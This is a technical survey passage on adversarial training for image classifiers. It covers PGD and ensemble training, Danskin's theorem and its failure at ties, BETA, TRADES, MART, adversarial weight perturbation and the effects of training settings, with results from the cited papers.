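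The same worry comes up in current work outside image classification. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes training against an adversary that tries to maximise a reconstruction loss. To save computation, the method keeps one set of perturbations throughout training and updates it with three gradient steps per batch. The paper acknowledges that training might trap this adversary in a local extremum and make its loss useless as a measure, so the adversary used for evaluation starts from new perturbations on each batch and takes more steps.

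### Attacks borrowed from other networks

One way to keep the network from weakening the attacks it trains on is to generate some of them using other networks. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues first train a few other networks and freeze them. For each batch, the program randomly picks either the current network or one of the frozen ones and computes one-step attacks on it. Changing the current network's weights cannot weaken an attack from a frozen network, so the only way to lower the loss on that attack is to classify the image correctly.

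Ensemble training was tested with attacks from networks that had played no part in training. On the strongest of these attacks, an ordinary Inception v3 got 51.2% of images wrong, and one trained only on its own one-step attacks got 40.8% wrong. Ensemble training reduced this to about 34%, but raised the error on clean images from 22.0% to between 23.6% and 24.2%. A larger network trained the same way, Inception ResNet v2, got 27.0% wrong under attack and 20.2% wrong on clean images.

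This larger network ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences against black-box attacks. Most of the leading entries in the final round built on it. The final winner, which used a new method to remove the perturbation from the image, averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% on its worst attack. An entry that randomly altered each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network had at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack submitted.

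Even so, ensemble training is a defence against attackers who don't have the weights. Under white-box attacks with a random step or several gradient steps, it did about as badly as ordinary one-step training. Those attacks use the current network's gradients to search for adversarial examples, and examples generated from the frozen networks only roughly approximate what that search would find.

### Training on PGD

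Mądry and colleagues kept the current network as the target and improved the search for attacks. They first asked whether PGD could solve the inner problem, since the loss has many separate peaks and a gradient search may stop at a low one.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran PGD on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from random points within the perturbation set. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps, at a similar height each time. For five images from each dataset, the paper repeated this from 100,000 starting points, for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. PGD found many different peaks, but which one it reached hardly affected the loss. The peaks lay about as far apart as random points in the set, and the loss dipped along the line between any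 two of them. The peaks were also much lower on adversarially trained networks.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a universal first-order adversary. First-order attacks use only gradients, and if none of them can find a much higher loss than PGD does, then a network that resists PGD will resist them all. They compare this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it, even though an attack exists in principle.

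They then trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways, with ε = 8. For the PGD-trained network, the PGD column shows accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network has both faults. It does better on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, which is label leaking, and PGD fools it every time. It does worse under PGD than a network with no defence, even though its average loss on its training attacks was only 0.0056. The training loss alone would have made the worst-case problem look nearly solved. Mądry and colleagues note that FGSM is a reasonable training attack when ε is small, because the loss is then close enough to linear across the whole perturbation set.

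Of the three networks, only the PGD-trained one has real robustness, although it still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on examples generated with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. The PGD-trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starts.

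Results on MNIST probably overstate how well the method works. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and the attack can change each by at most 0.3, so a network can undo most of the attack by rounding. Mądry and colleagues found that their network's first layer had learned to apply thresholds of roughly this kind, and Tramèr and colleagues report that such rounding gives similar robustness without adversarial training. There is no equivalent trick for CIFAR-10, because photographs contain every shade in between.

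### Network size

PGD training also needs a bigger network. The network must keep its decision boundary out of a box of side 2ε around each image, which generally requires a more complicated boundary than separating the clean images alone.

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST by starting with a very small network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks learned to read digits well under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave the same label to every image. If a network is too simple to resist the attacks, confident predictions lead to a very high loss on the attacked images, so ignoring the input can give the lowest loss the network can reach.

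*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* compares a network on CIFAR-10 with a version ten times as wide. After PGD training, the average loss on the training attacks was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.022 for the wide one. The gain on test images was much smaller. Clean accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, but robust accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%, so the extra capacity mostly helped the network fit attacks on the training images.

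Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on ImageNet when they varied the width of Inception v3 from half to twice its normal size. Wider adversarially trained networks were consistently more robust to one-step attacks, and usually to iterative ones. These results fit their suspicion that iterative training had failed because the networks were too small, but the two groups' datasets and training settings differ too much to confirm it.

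### Is PGD a universal adversary?

The 100,000 restarts are good evidence that PGD is consistent, but not that it finds the maximum. Random restarts can miss a higher peak if PGD reaches it from very few starting points. Suppose PGD reaches the peak only if the initial perturbations to 17 particular pixel values all have the correct sign. The chance of this is one in 131,072 for each random start, so there is a 47% chance that all 100,000 starts would miss the peak. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a peak could easily be far harder to find. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist, and argue only that gradient-based attacks will struggle to find them.

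Small differences in loss can also matter when an image is close to the decision boundary, and one successful run out of many is enough to fool the network. On the MNIST network, going from one start to 20 lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD from 93.2% to 90.4%. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a larger effect on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell to 52.9% with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, although this was measured on a subset of 1,000 images. Lengthening the attack to 100 steps without those restarts had lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, so a small change from adding steps may not mean that the search has converged.

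Other gradient attacks also find somewhat more adversarial examples than plain PGD. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) targeted each wrong label in turn instead of just raising the cross-entropy. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the networks published by Mądry and colleagues to 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10. These figures are only one or two points below the original ones, so the conjecture has held up fairly well for these two networks. The 2022 conjugate-gradient paper finds that PGD-type searches tend to move towards the same local optimum, and that its own attack, which changes direction more, succeeds more often. If so, some of the agreement between restarts may reflect the search method as well as the shape of the loss.

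To measure how much PGD misses, we need the true maximum, which we can compute for small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use the fact that each ReLU is either off, with an output of zero, or on. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the attack is easy to solve. Their solver gives a yes-or-no variable to each ReLU that an allowed change to the input could switch. It then searches the combinations, ruling out whole groups at a time, until it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

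They applied this to a PGD-trained MNIST network with 400 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. The network got 4.02% of clean digits wrong and 9.03% wrong under PGD, and the true worst-case figure was 9.74%. PGD had missed about one in eight of the digits that an attack could turn from right to wrong. The gap grew with ε. For another network at ε = 0.4, PGD found an error rate of 39.22% when the true rate was 48.98%, missing over 40% of the vulnerable digits. That network was trained on a provable upper bound instead of PGD, so PGD-trained networks may not show the larger gap. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) attacked MNIST digits by solving a convex approximation of the inner problem, and found adversarial examples for 30% of the digits on which PGD had failed.

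*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an attack that PGD missed. A network still classified a handwritten 8 correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 starts, with ε = 0.1, but an exact solver found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a 2. The paper gives two reasons. The harmful change lay in a corner of the perturbation set, and PGD's fixed-size steps bounced between the edges without landing there. Across much of the set, the gradient also pointed towards a different peak in the loss, where the network still classified the digit correctly.

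Exact solvers are too slow for the large networks that people want to defend. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) still describes these solvers as computationally intensive. For large networks, researchers instead test with several different attacks and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. AutoAttack, the standard test, works this way.

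## Does the weight update reduce the worst-case loss?

At each training step, the program attacks an image, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked image, and moves the weights a small step against that gradient. This lowers the loss on that attacked image, but the adversary chooses again after the weights have moved. If some other change to the image now causes a higher loss than the old one did before the step, the step has made the model less robust.

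### Danskin's theorem

For one image x with label y, let g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y) be the loss under the change δ, and let φ(θ) be the highest value of g over the perturbation set 𝒮. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s gives the rate at which φ rises when the weights move in a direction h:

$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

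Here 𝒮*(θ) is the set of every δ that reaches the maximum at the current weights θ. The theorem requires 𝒮 to be closed and bounded, as the usual norm limits are. It also requires the gradient of g with respect to θ to exist and to vary continuously with both θ and δ.

If there is only one worst change, δ*, the formula simplifies to ∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*), so the gradient at the attacked image is the gradient of the worst-case loss.

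The adversary's reply to a weight update hardly matters when the step is short. In an invented model with one weight θ and a loss of θδ − δ²/2, the worst change is δ = θ. At θ = 3, the worst-case loss is 4.5 and the gradient with respect to the weight is 3. Lowering the weight to 2.9 would reduce the loss to 4.2 if δ stayed at 3. The adversary's best reply, δ = 2.9, raises it only to 4.205. With a step a tenth as long, the reply would raise the loss by only a hundredth as much.

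In practice, the training program can treat the attacked image as an ordinary training image and doesn't have to work out how the attack depends on the weights.

### Kinks and imperfect attacks

Neural networks break the theorem's assumptions in at least two ways, both of which Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. The gradient jumps at the corner in each ReLU and at similar corners in max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values. Mądry and colleagues argue that these corners make up a vanishingly small part of the space, so training should never land exactly on one.

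PGD may also find a peak of the loss that is not the highest. For this case, Mądry and colleagues imagine a smaller perturbation set around this peak, in which no other peak is higher, and apply the theorem to an adversary confined to that set. This is a reasonable argument that training makes progress against the attack PGD found, but the loss could still rise elsewhere in 𝒮. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out a worse possibility, that the gradient at a wrongly chosen perturbation is zero and training stalls while the worst-case loss is still high.

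*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the inner search is inexact, and relies on the observation that adversarial training seems to work anyway.

### When two attacks tie

Another problem remains even with smooth networks and perfect attacks. Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that a small step against the gradient computed at any worst change lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false when there are several worst changes.

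Suppose a model has two weights, and two changes to an image, A and B, tie for the highest loss. The gradient with respect to the weights is a = (1, 0) under A and b = (−0.5, 1) under B. If the losses are roughly linear over the step, the effects of three possible steps are:

| Step | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −a = (−1, 0) | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −b = (0.5, −1) | +0.5 | −1.25 | +0.5 |
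| (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Training takes the first step if the attack returns A and the second if it returns B. Both steps raise the worst-case loss, even though the third step would lower it. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it only makes the increase smaller.

In their proof, Mądry and colleagues set h equal to the gradient at one worst change. They correctly used the formula to show that φ rises in that direction, but wrongly concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. That would follow if φ were smooth, but φ has a kink at a tie and can rise in both directions, as height does at the bottom of a V. In the example, the worst-case loss rises along both a and −a. Cevher's lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023) gives a simpler case, in which the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ ties, and the gradient at δ = 1 is 1. A step against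 that gradient moves θ below 0, which raises |θ|.

Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties may not be. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, slides for a later seminar, Cevher shows that searches from different starting points end at clearly different changes with similar losses, much as Mądry and colleagues found with their 100,000 restarts. If the loss under B starts 0.01 below the loss under A, a step along −a lowers the worst-case loss only if it is shorter than 0.02. A longer step raises the loss under B above the old maximum.

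### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, set out the steps:

1. Run the attack M times from different starting points.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights for each of the M attacks.
3. Find the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length, using weights that are at least zero and add up to 1.
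4. Rescale that average to length 1 and step against it.

For the two gradients above, the shortest average is about (0.31, 0.46), which gives the step (−0.55, −0.83). This step lowers the loss under both A and B by 0.55. A step of the same length in the direction (−1, −1) would lower the worst-case loss by only 0.35.

The gains on real networks were limited. Latorre and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, in networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs and no batch normalisation (a common technique that rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the batch), robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. On networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, which they say current theory cannot explain. Cevher, a co-author, tells students that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

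One likely reason is that the next update corrects the error. In the example, the step along −a leaves B with the higher loss, so the next attack finds B and the weights move along −b. After both steps, the loss under A is 0.5 lower than at the start and the loss under B is 0.75 lower.

DDi's large advantage on text mostly disappeared when the classifier's confidence was rescaled. Raina and colleagues used DDi to train a classifier of film reviews and tested it with an attack that swaps words for synonyms. It got 61.1% of the attacked reviews right, compared with 20.4% for an ordinary model and 26.7% for one trained with PGD. But it was almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction, so the attack had little information about which swaps were helping. After Raina and colleagues rescaled the confidence, which leaves the predictions unchanged, accuracy under attack fell to 23.1%.

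They traced the overconfidence to step 4, which rescales every update to the same length. Adding that rescaling to ordinary training, with no attacks, raised the apparent accuracy to 53.0%. The choice of direction may still have helped a little, because a version of DDi with seven attack steps instead of three still had 31.2% accuracy after the correction.

### Does the attacker maximise the right thing?

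So far, the worst change has meant the one with the highest loss. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) object that an attacker wants the model to make a mistake, and cross-entropy is only a stand-in for mistakes. Researchers use it because the error itself is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so it has no useful gradient.

Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the classification error, so a defender who lowers it also limits the error. But an attacker who raises it does not necessarily raise the error, which can stay at zero.

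A slide in Cevher's lecture gives an example with four classes. One change to an image leads to the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), with the correct class first, so the model misclassifies the image with a loss of 0.71. Another change leads to (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25), so the model classifies the image correctly, but with a loss of 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the second change, even though it doesn't cause an error.

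Robey and colleagues show that this can happen with a real attack on a simple linear classifier. The classifier takes two coordinates and scores three classes as −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class and gets the scores (1, 0, 0). If the change to the input has an ℓ2 limit of 0.8, cross-entropy is highest when the change is (0, 0.8). This gives a loss of 0.97 and scores of (0.2, 0, 0), so the classifier is still right. The change (0.57, 0.57) has a lower loss, 0.92, but gives the third class the highest score, so the classifier is wrong.

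The problem can occur only with three or more classes. With two, the loss rises exactly when the correct class's lead shrinks, so the input change that produces the highest loss is also the one most likely to cause a mistake.

Robey and colleagues therefore give the two sides different objectives. Let f_j be the model's score for class j before the scores become probabilities. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but the attacker maximises the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one:

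$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\max_{j\neq y}\;\big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

In a zero-sum game, one side's loss is the other's gain. That is no longer true, which explains the paper's title. If the largest lead is positive, x + δ* is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists within 𝒮. The attacker can now use gradients to solve the original problem of causing a mistake.

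The algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class, projecting back into the perturbation set after every step. It keeps the change with the largest lead, then trains the network on the changed image with cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The table gives percentages of test images. "Best" is the version that did best on held-out images during training, and "last" is the version at the end of training.

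| Training attack | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 83.7 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 |
| 10-step BETA | 85.4 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| 20-step BETA | 82.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 45.3 |

BETA's main benefit comes late in training. The PGD-trained network loses over six points between its best and last versions, a decline known as robust overfitting, while the BETA-trained networks hardly change. If training stops at the right time, ten-step BETA is about as robust as ten-step PGD. It also needs far more computation, because it runs nine searches per image with ten classes and would run 99 with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

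BETA seems more useful as a test. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's and ran about five times as fast.

A low worst-case cross-entropy guarantees a low worst-case error, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they also argue that using cross-entropy for both sides "voids all guarantees" on robustness. The bound guarantees nothing only when the average loss stays above ln 2, as it did for the narrow CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, because it then allows a mistake on every image.

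### Equilibria and randomised classifiers

In game theory, an equilibrium between the classifier and the attacker is a pair of strategies such that neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show why there may be no equilibrium if the classifier is a single fixed model.

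Half the data lie at the point 0 with the label −1. The other half have the label +1 and are split equally between the points −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. Only two classifiers are available: one predicts +1 to the left of −½, the other predicts +1 to the right of ½, and each predicts −1 everywhere else.

Each classifier mislabels a quarter of the data without an attack and all of it under attack. The attacker fools the left-hand classifier by moving the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0. That classifier already mislabels the points at 1 without an attack.

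Now suppose the classifier tosses a coin to decide which of the two rules to use, and the attacker can't see the result. Moving the points at 0 to one side fools only one of the two rules, so it works half the time. The attacker can still move all the +1 points to 0, where both rules fail. The expected error falls from 1 to ¾.

If the attacker always moved the points at 0 to the right, the classifier could switch to the left-hand rule and cut its error to ½. The attacker would then switch sides, and so on without end. If the attacker also tosses a coin to choose the side, neither can gain by changing, and the error stays at ¾. (The example depends on having only these two rules, since a classifier that always answered −1 would be wrong just half the time.)

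Meunier and colleagues prove a general version for bounded losses, including the error itself. When both sides can randomise, the best achievable loss is the same whichever side commits first, and there is always a pair of strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. They also give algorithms for training a mixture of networks and choosing how often to use each.

Even without an equilibrium, adversarial training has a lowest worst-case loss to aim for, because the classifier commits first and the attacker replies. But the lack of an equilibrium means that a single network may be unable to reach the loss that a mixture of networks could. Meunier and colleagues show that the attacker gains nothing by randomising against a fixed classifier, whether or not that classifier is itself randomised. The mixture's advantage depends on the attacker not knowing which network will answer, and it shrinks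 if the attacker can keep trying. For example, an attack that works half the time has a ¾ probability of succeeding at least once in two independent tries.

### What the theory covers

The strongest results are for losses that are convex in the weights, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys. Linear classifiers with the usual losses are the main example. The worst-case loss is then convex too, and the weight gradient computed at any input change that truly maximises the loss is a subgradient, the standard substitute for a gradient at a kink. A single step can still raise the worst-case loss, as in the two-attack example, but subgradient steps approach the minimum if they shrink at a suitable rate, which is a textbook result.

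For smooth networks, the update is a true gradient step on the worst-case loss when only one change to the input maximises the loss. The penalised problem of Sinha and colleagues meets this condition when the penalty is large enough, because its inner problem then has a single maximum. Robey and colleagues also cite Mianjy and Arora's convergence guarantees for binary classification, where the adversary maximises a modified cross-entropy.

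None of this covers the usual case of a deep ReLU network trained on PGD attacks, where the evidence that the update works is mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on their training attacks fall steadily, but those were only the losses that PGD found, and the worst-case loss may be higher. Their FGSM-trained network also reached a very low training loss, yet had no robustness to PGD. Testing with a stronger attack than the one used in training gives better evidence, and their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network still classified nearly half of the test images correctly under a longer PGD search.

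## Loss functions and settings of a working recipe

Someone who trains a robust image classifier has to choose a loss, an attack, a network and about a dozen settings. Ordinary settings can matter more than new losses, which get most of the attention. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings behind 21 methods for CIFAR-10. Weight decay, which most papers hardly discuss, varied by a factor of five, enough to change robust accuracy by six or seven percentage points.

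### Plain PGD training

The simplest recipe trains only on attacked images:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        δ ← random values between −ε and ε
        repeat K times:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
            clip δ to [−ε, ε], and x + δ to valid pixel values
        h ← gradient of the batch's average L(θ, x + δ, y)
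            with respect to θ
        θ ← θ − η · h
```

On CIFAR-10, common choices are ε = 8/255, K = 10 and α = 2/255. Pang and colleagues train for 110 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 128. They start with a learning rate η of 0.1 and divide it by 10 after epoch 100 and again after epoch 105.

This version has no extra loss setting to tune, but it also gives no direct control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

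### Clean error and boundary error

The robust error is the probability that at least one allowed change makes the classifier wrong. Making no change at all is allowed, so every image that the classifier gets wrong unaltered counts as a robust error. The other robust errors are images that it gets right unaltered but wrong after some allowed change. No image is in both groups, so the two probabilities add up:

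$$\underbrace{\Pr[\exists\,\delta\in\mathcal S: c(x+\delta)\neq y]}_{\text{robust error}}=\underbrace{\Pr[c(x)\neq y]}_{\text{clean error}}+\underbrace{\Pr[c(x)=y,\ \exists\,\delta\in\mathcal S: c(x+\delta)\neq c(x)]}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

Here c(x) is the label the classifier gives to x. In the last term c(x) equals y, so we can compare the attacked prediction with the clean prediction instead of with the correct label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call this term the boundary error, because the images it counts lie within the attacker's reach of the decision boundary. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 12.7% clean error and 54.2% error under PGD, so its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

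### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues replace each of the two errors with a smooth loss and put a weight, β, on the second:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

CE is cross-entropy and p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∑ₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when the probability lists p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. This method is called TRADES. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a closely related objective gives an upper bound on the robust error, and that no bound of its kind can be tighter for all data distributions. They describe the extension to more classes as a heuristic.

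The attack also changes, maximising the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The divergence is at its minimum at δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero and a search starting from that point would never move. TRADES therefore starts from tiny random noise.

Suppose two networks classify the same image, which has two possible labels. These probabilities are invented:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
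| Probability of correct label, clean | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Probability of correct label, attacked | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.223 | 0.598 |
| Divergence | 0.258 | 0.002 |
| TRADES loss, β = 1 | 0.481 | 0.600 |
| TRADES loss, β = 5 | 1.513 | 0.607 |

Network A classifies the clean image more confidently than network B but misclassifies the attacked one. Network B classifies both correctly, by a small margin. The loss is lower for A at β = 1 and lower for B at β = 5, and the two losses are equal at about β = 1.46. Real networks show the same pattern. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 44.7% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%.

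*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) finds that TRADES training is unstable more often when β is small, and that PGD then overstates the network's robustness.

Most of TRADES's original lead over plain PGD training came from differences in training settings. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, the original TRADES network has a robust accuracy of 53.1% and the network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.0%. Both are WideResNet-34-10s, which have 34 layers and ten times the standard width. When Pang and colleagues trained this architecture both ways with the same, stronger weight decay, TRADES reached 53.8% and plain PGD 52.2%, and TRADES had two points less clean accuracy.

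### MART and misclassified images

TRADES gives every image the same β. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether images that the network gets wrong even without an attack should be treated differently. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD, picked out the 13% of training images that it misclassified, and trained it again without attacking those images. Robustness dropped sharply, but it changed little when they instead left an equal number of correctly classified images unattacked.

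For the misclassified images, the strength of the attack hardly mattered, and FGSM worked about as well as PGD. Adding a divergence term to their loss helped a lot. The resulting method, MART, uses this loss for each image:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

BCE, or "boosted" cross-entropy, adds −ln(1 − q) to the usual loss, where q is the highest probability the network gives to any wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y(x) is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability on the clean image. If that probability is 0.2, the factor is 0.8, which is sixteen times the factor of 0.05 for a probability of 0.95. The attack maximises ordinary cross-entropy, and λ is about 5.

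Under 20-step PGD, MART reached 58.6% with a WideResNet-34-10, compared with 56.4% for TRADES and 52.7% for plain PGD training. Under AutoAttack, MART falls from first place to last. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports 51.1% for MART, 53.1% for TRADES and 52.6% for a better-tuned plain PGD network. The networks did not all have the same settings, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. But MART loses 7.5 points from PGD to AutoAttack, while plain PGD training loses 3.5, which suggests that part of MART's advantage comes from making PGD less effective.

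Researchers are still studying which images to attack during training, and how hard. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still uses plain PGD, TRADES and MART as benchmarks. It examines images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack a tenth of the usual size can make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on those images hardly changed robustness and could improve clean accuracy, but weakening it on the other correctly classified images did serious damage.

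### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images. The aim is to find weights in a wide, flat region of low loss instead of a narrow dip, because flatter regions tend to go with a smaller gap between robustness on training and test images. The objective adds a change v to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal S}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\ \text{for every layer } l$$

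Each image has its own δ, but one v applies to the whole batch. Its limit is relative to the size of each layer's weights, because in a ReLU network one can multiply one layer by ten and divide the next by ten without changing the output. A training step works as follows:

1. Attack the images with PGD.
2. Move the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images.
3. Compute the weight gradient at this worse position.
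4. Return to the original weights and apply the update there.

With γ = 0.005, AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.6% to 54.0% for plain PGD training and from 53.1% to 56.2% for TRADES. The TRADES gain is probably closer to two and a half points, since Pang and colleagues' better-tuned TRADES baseline already reached 53.8%. AWP adds about 8% to training time, so it is worth using. Random weight changes of the same size have almost no effect.

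### Settings tested one at a time

Pang and colleagues started from plain PGD training with a weight decay of 0.0005 and varied one setting at a time. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Change | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.0001 → 0.0005 | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.9 → 86.1 | 46.4 → 52.2 |
| Label smoothing 0 → 0.2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1 → 86.1 | 52.2 → 53.0 |
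| ReLU → Softplus | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1 → 86.6 | 52.2 → 52.7 |
| Batch normalisation in evaluation mode during attacks | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1 → 87.4 | 52.2 → 51.9 |
| Double the width | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1 → 87.0 | 52.2 → 53.3 |
| SGD → Adam | ResNet-18 | 82.5 → 83.2 | 48.5 → 44.0 |
| Stop attacks early | ResNet-18 | 82.5 → 86.5 | 48.5 → 46.6 |

The AWP experiments had standard deviations of up to 0.4 points between repeated runs, so differences of half a point are weak evidence.

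**Weight decay** shrinks every weight slightly at each update. It had by far the largest effect on robustness but barely changed clean accuracy, so tuning it on clean images would not identify the better value. With weaker decay, the network learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner.

**Label smoothing** lowers the 100% target for the correct class and spreads the remainder over the other classes. With ten classes and smoothing of 0.1, the usual version sets the target at 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. Moderate smoothing helped a little, but on ResNet-18 the benefit was smaller at 0.4. Smoothing can also mask gradients, so Pang and colleagues advise testing smoothed models especially carefully.

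**Smooth activations**, such as Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), round off the ReLU's corner. They helped more clearly on the small ResNet-18 than on wide networks. Many of the most robust networks use SiLU, which multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. Its output dips slightly below zero, so Pang and colleagues' suspicion that activations with negative outputs do worse isn't a reliable rule.

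**Batch normalisation** uses the current batch's mean and variance in training mode and updates running averages of them, which it uses in evaluation mode. If the attack runs in training mode, the running averages include images from every intermediate PGD step, even though the network never trains on those images. Evaluation mode is the better setting for the attack because switching to it raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points across six architectures and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points.

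**Early stopping of the attack** ends the PGD search soon after it fools the network. This raised clean accuracy by four points and lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by only 0.9 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about twice as much.

The gains do not simply add up. The WideResNet-34-10 reached 53.0% with Softplus and label smoothing of 0.1 together, the same as with smoothing of 0.2 alone. Among architectures of similar size, DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, had the highest clean and robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues recommend networks with such shortcuts between layers, which WideResNets also have.

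### Weight averaging

Training on small batches makes the weights jump around from one update to the next. Weight averaging keeps a second, smoother copy and uses it as the final model:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\tau\,\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With a decay τ of 0.995, each new set of weights contributes 0.5% to the average, and its influence halves about every 138 updates. Training does not use the averaged copy to generate attacks or compute gradients, so keeping it requires little beyond extra memory.

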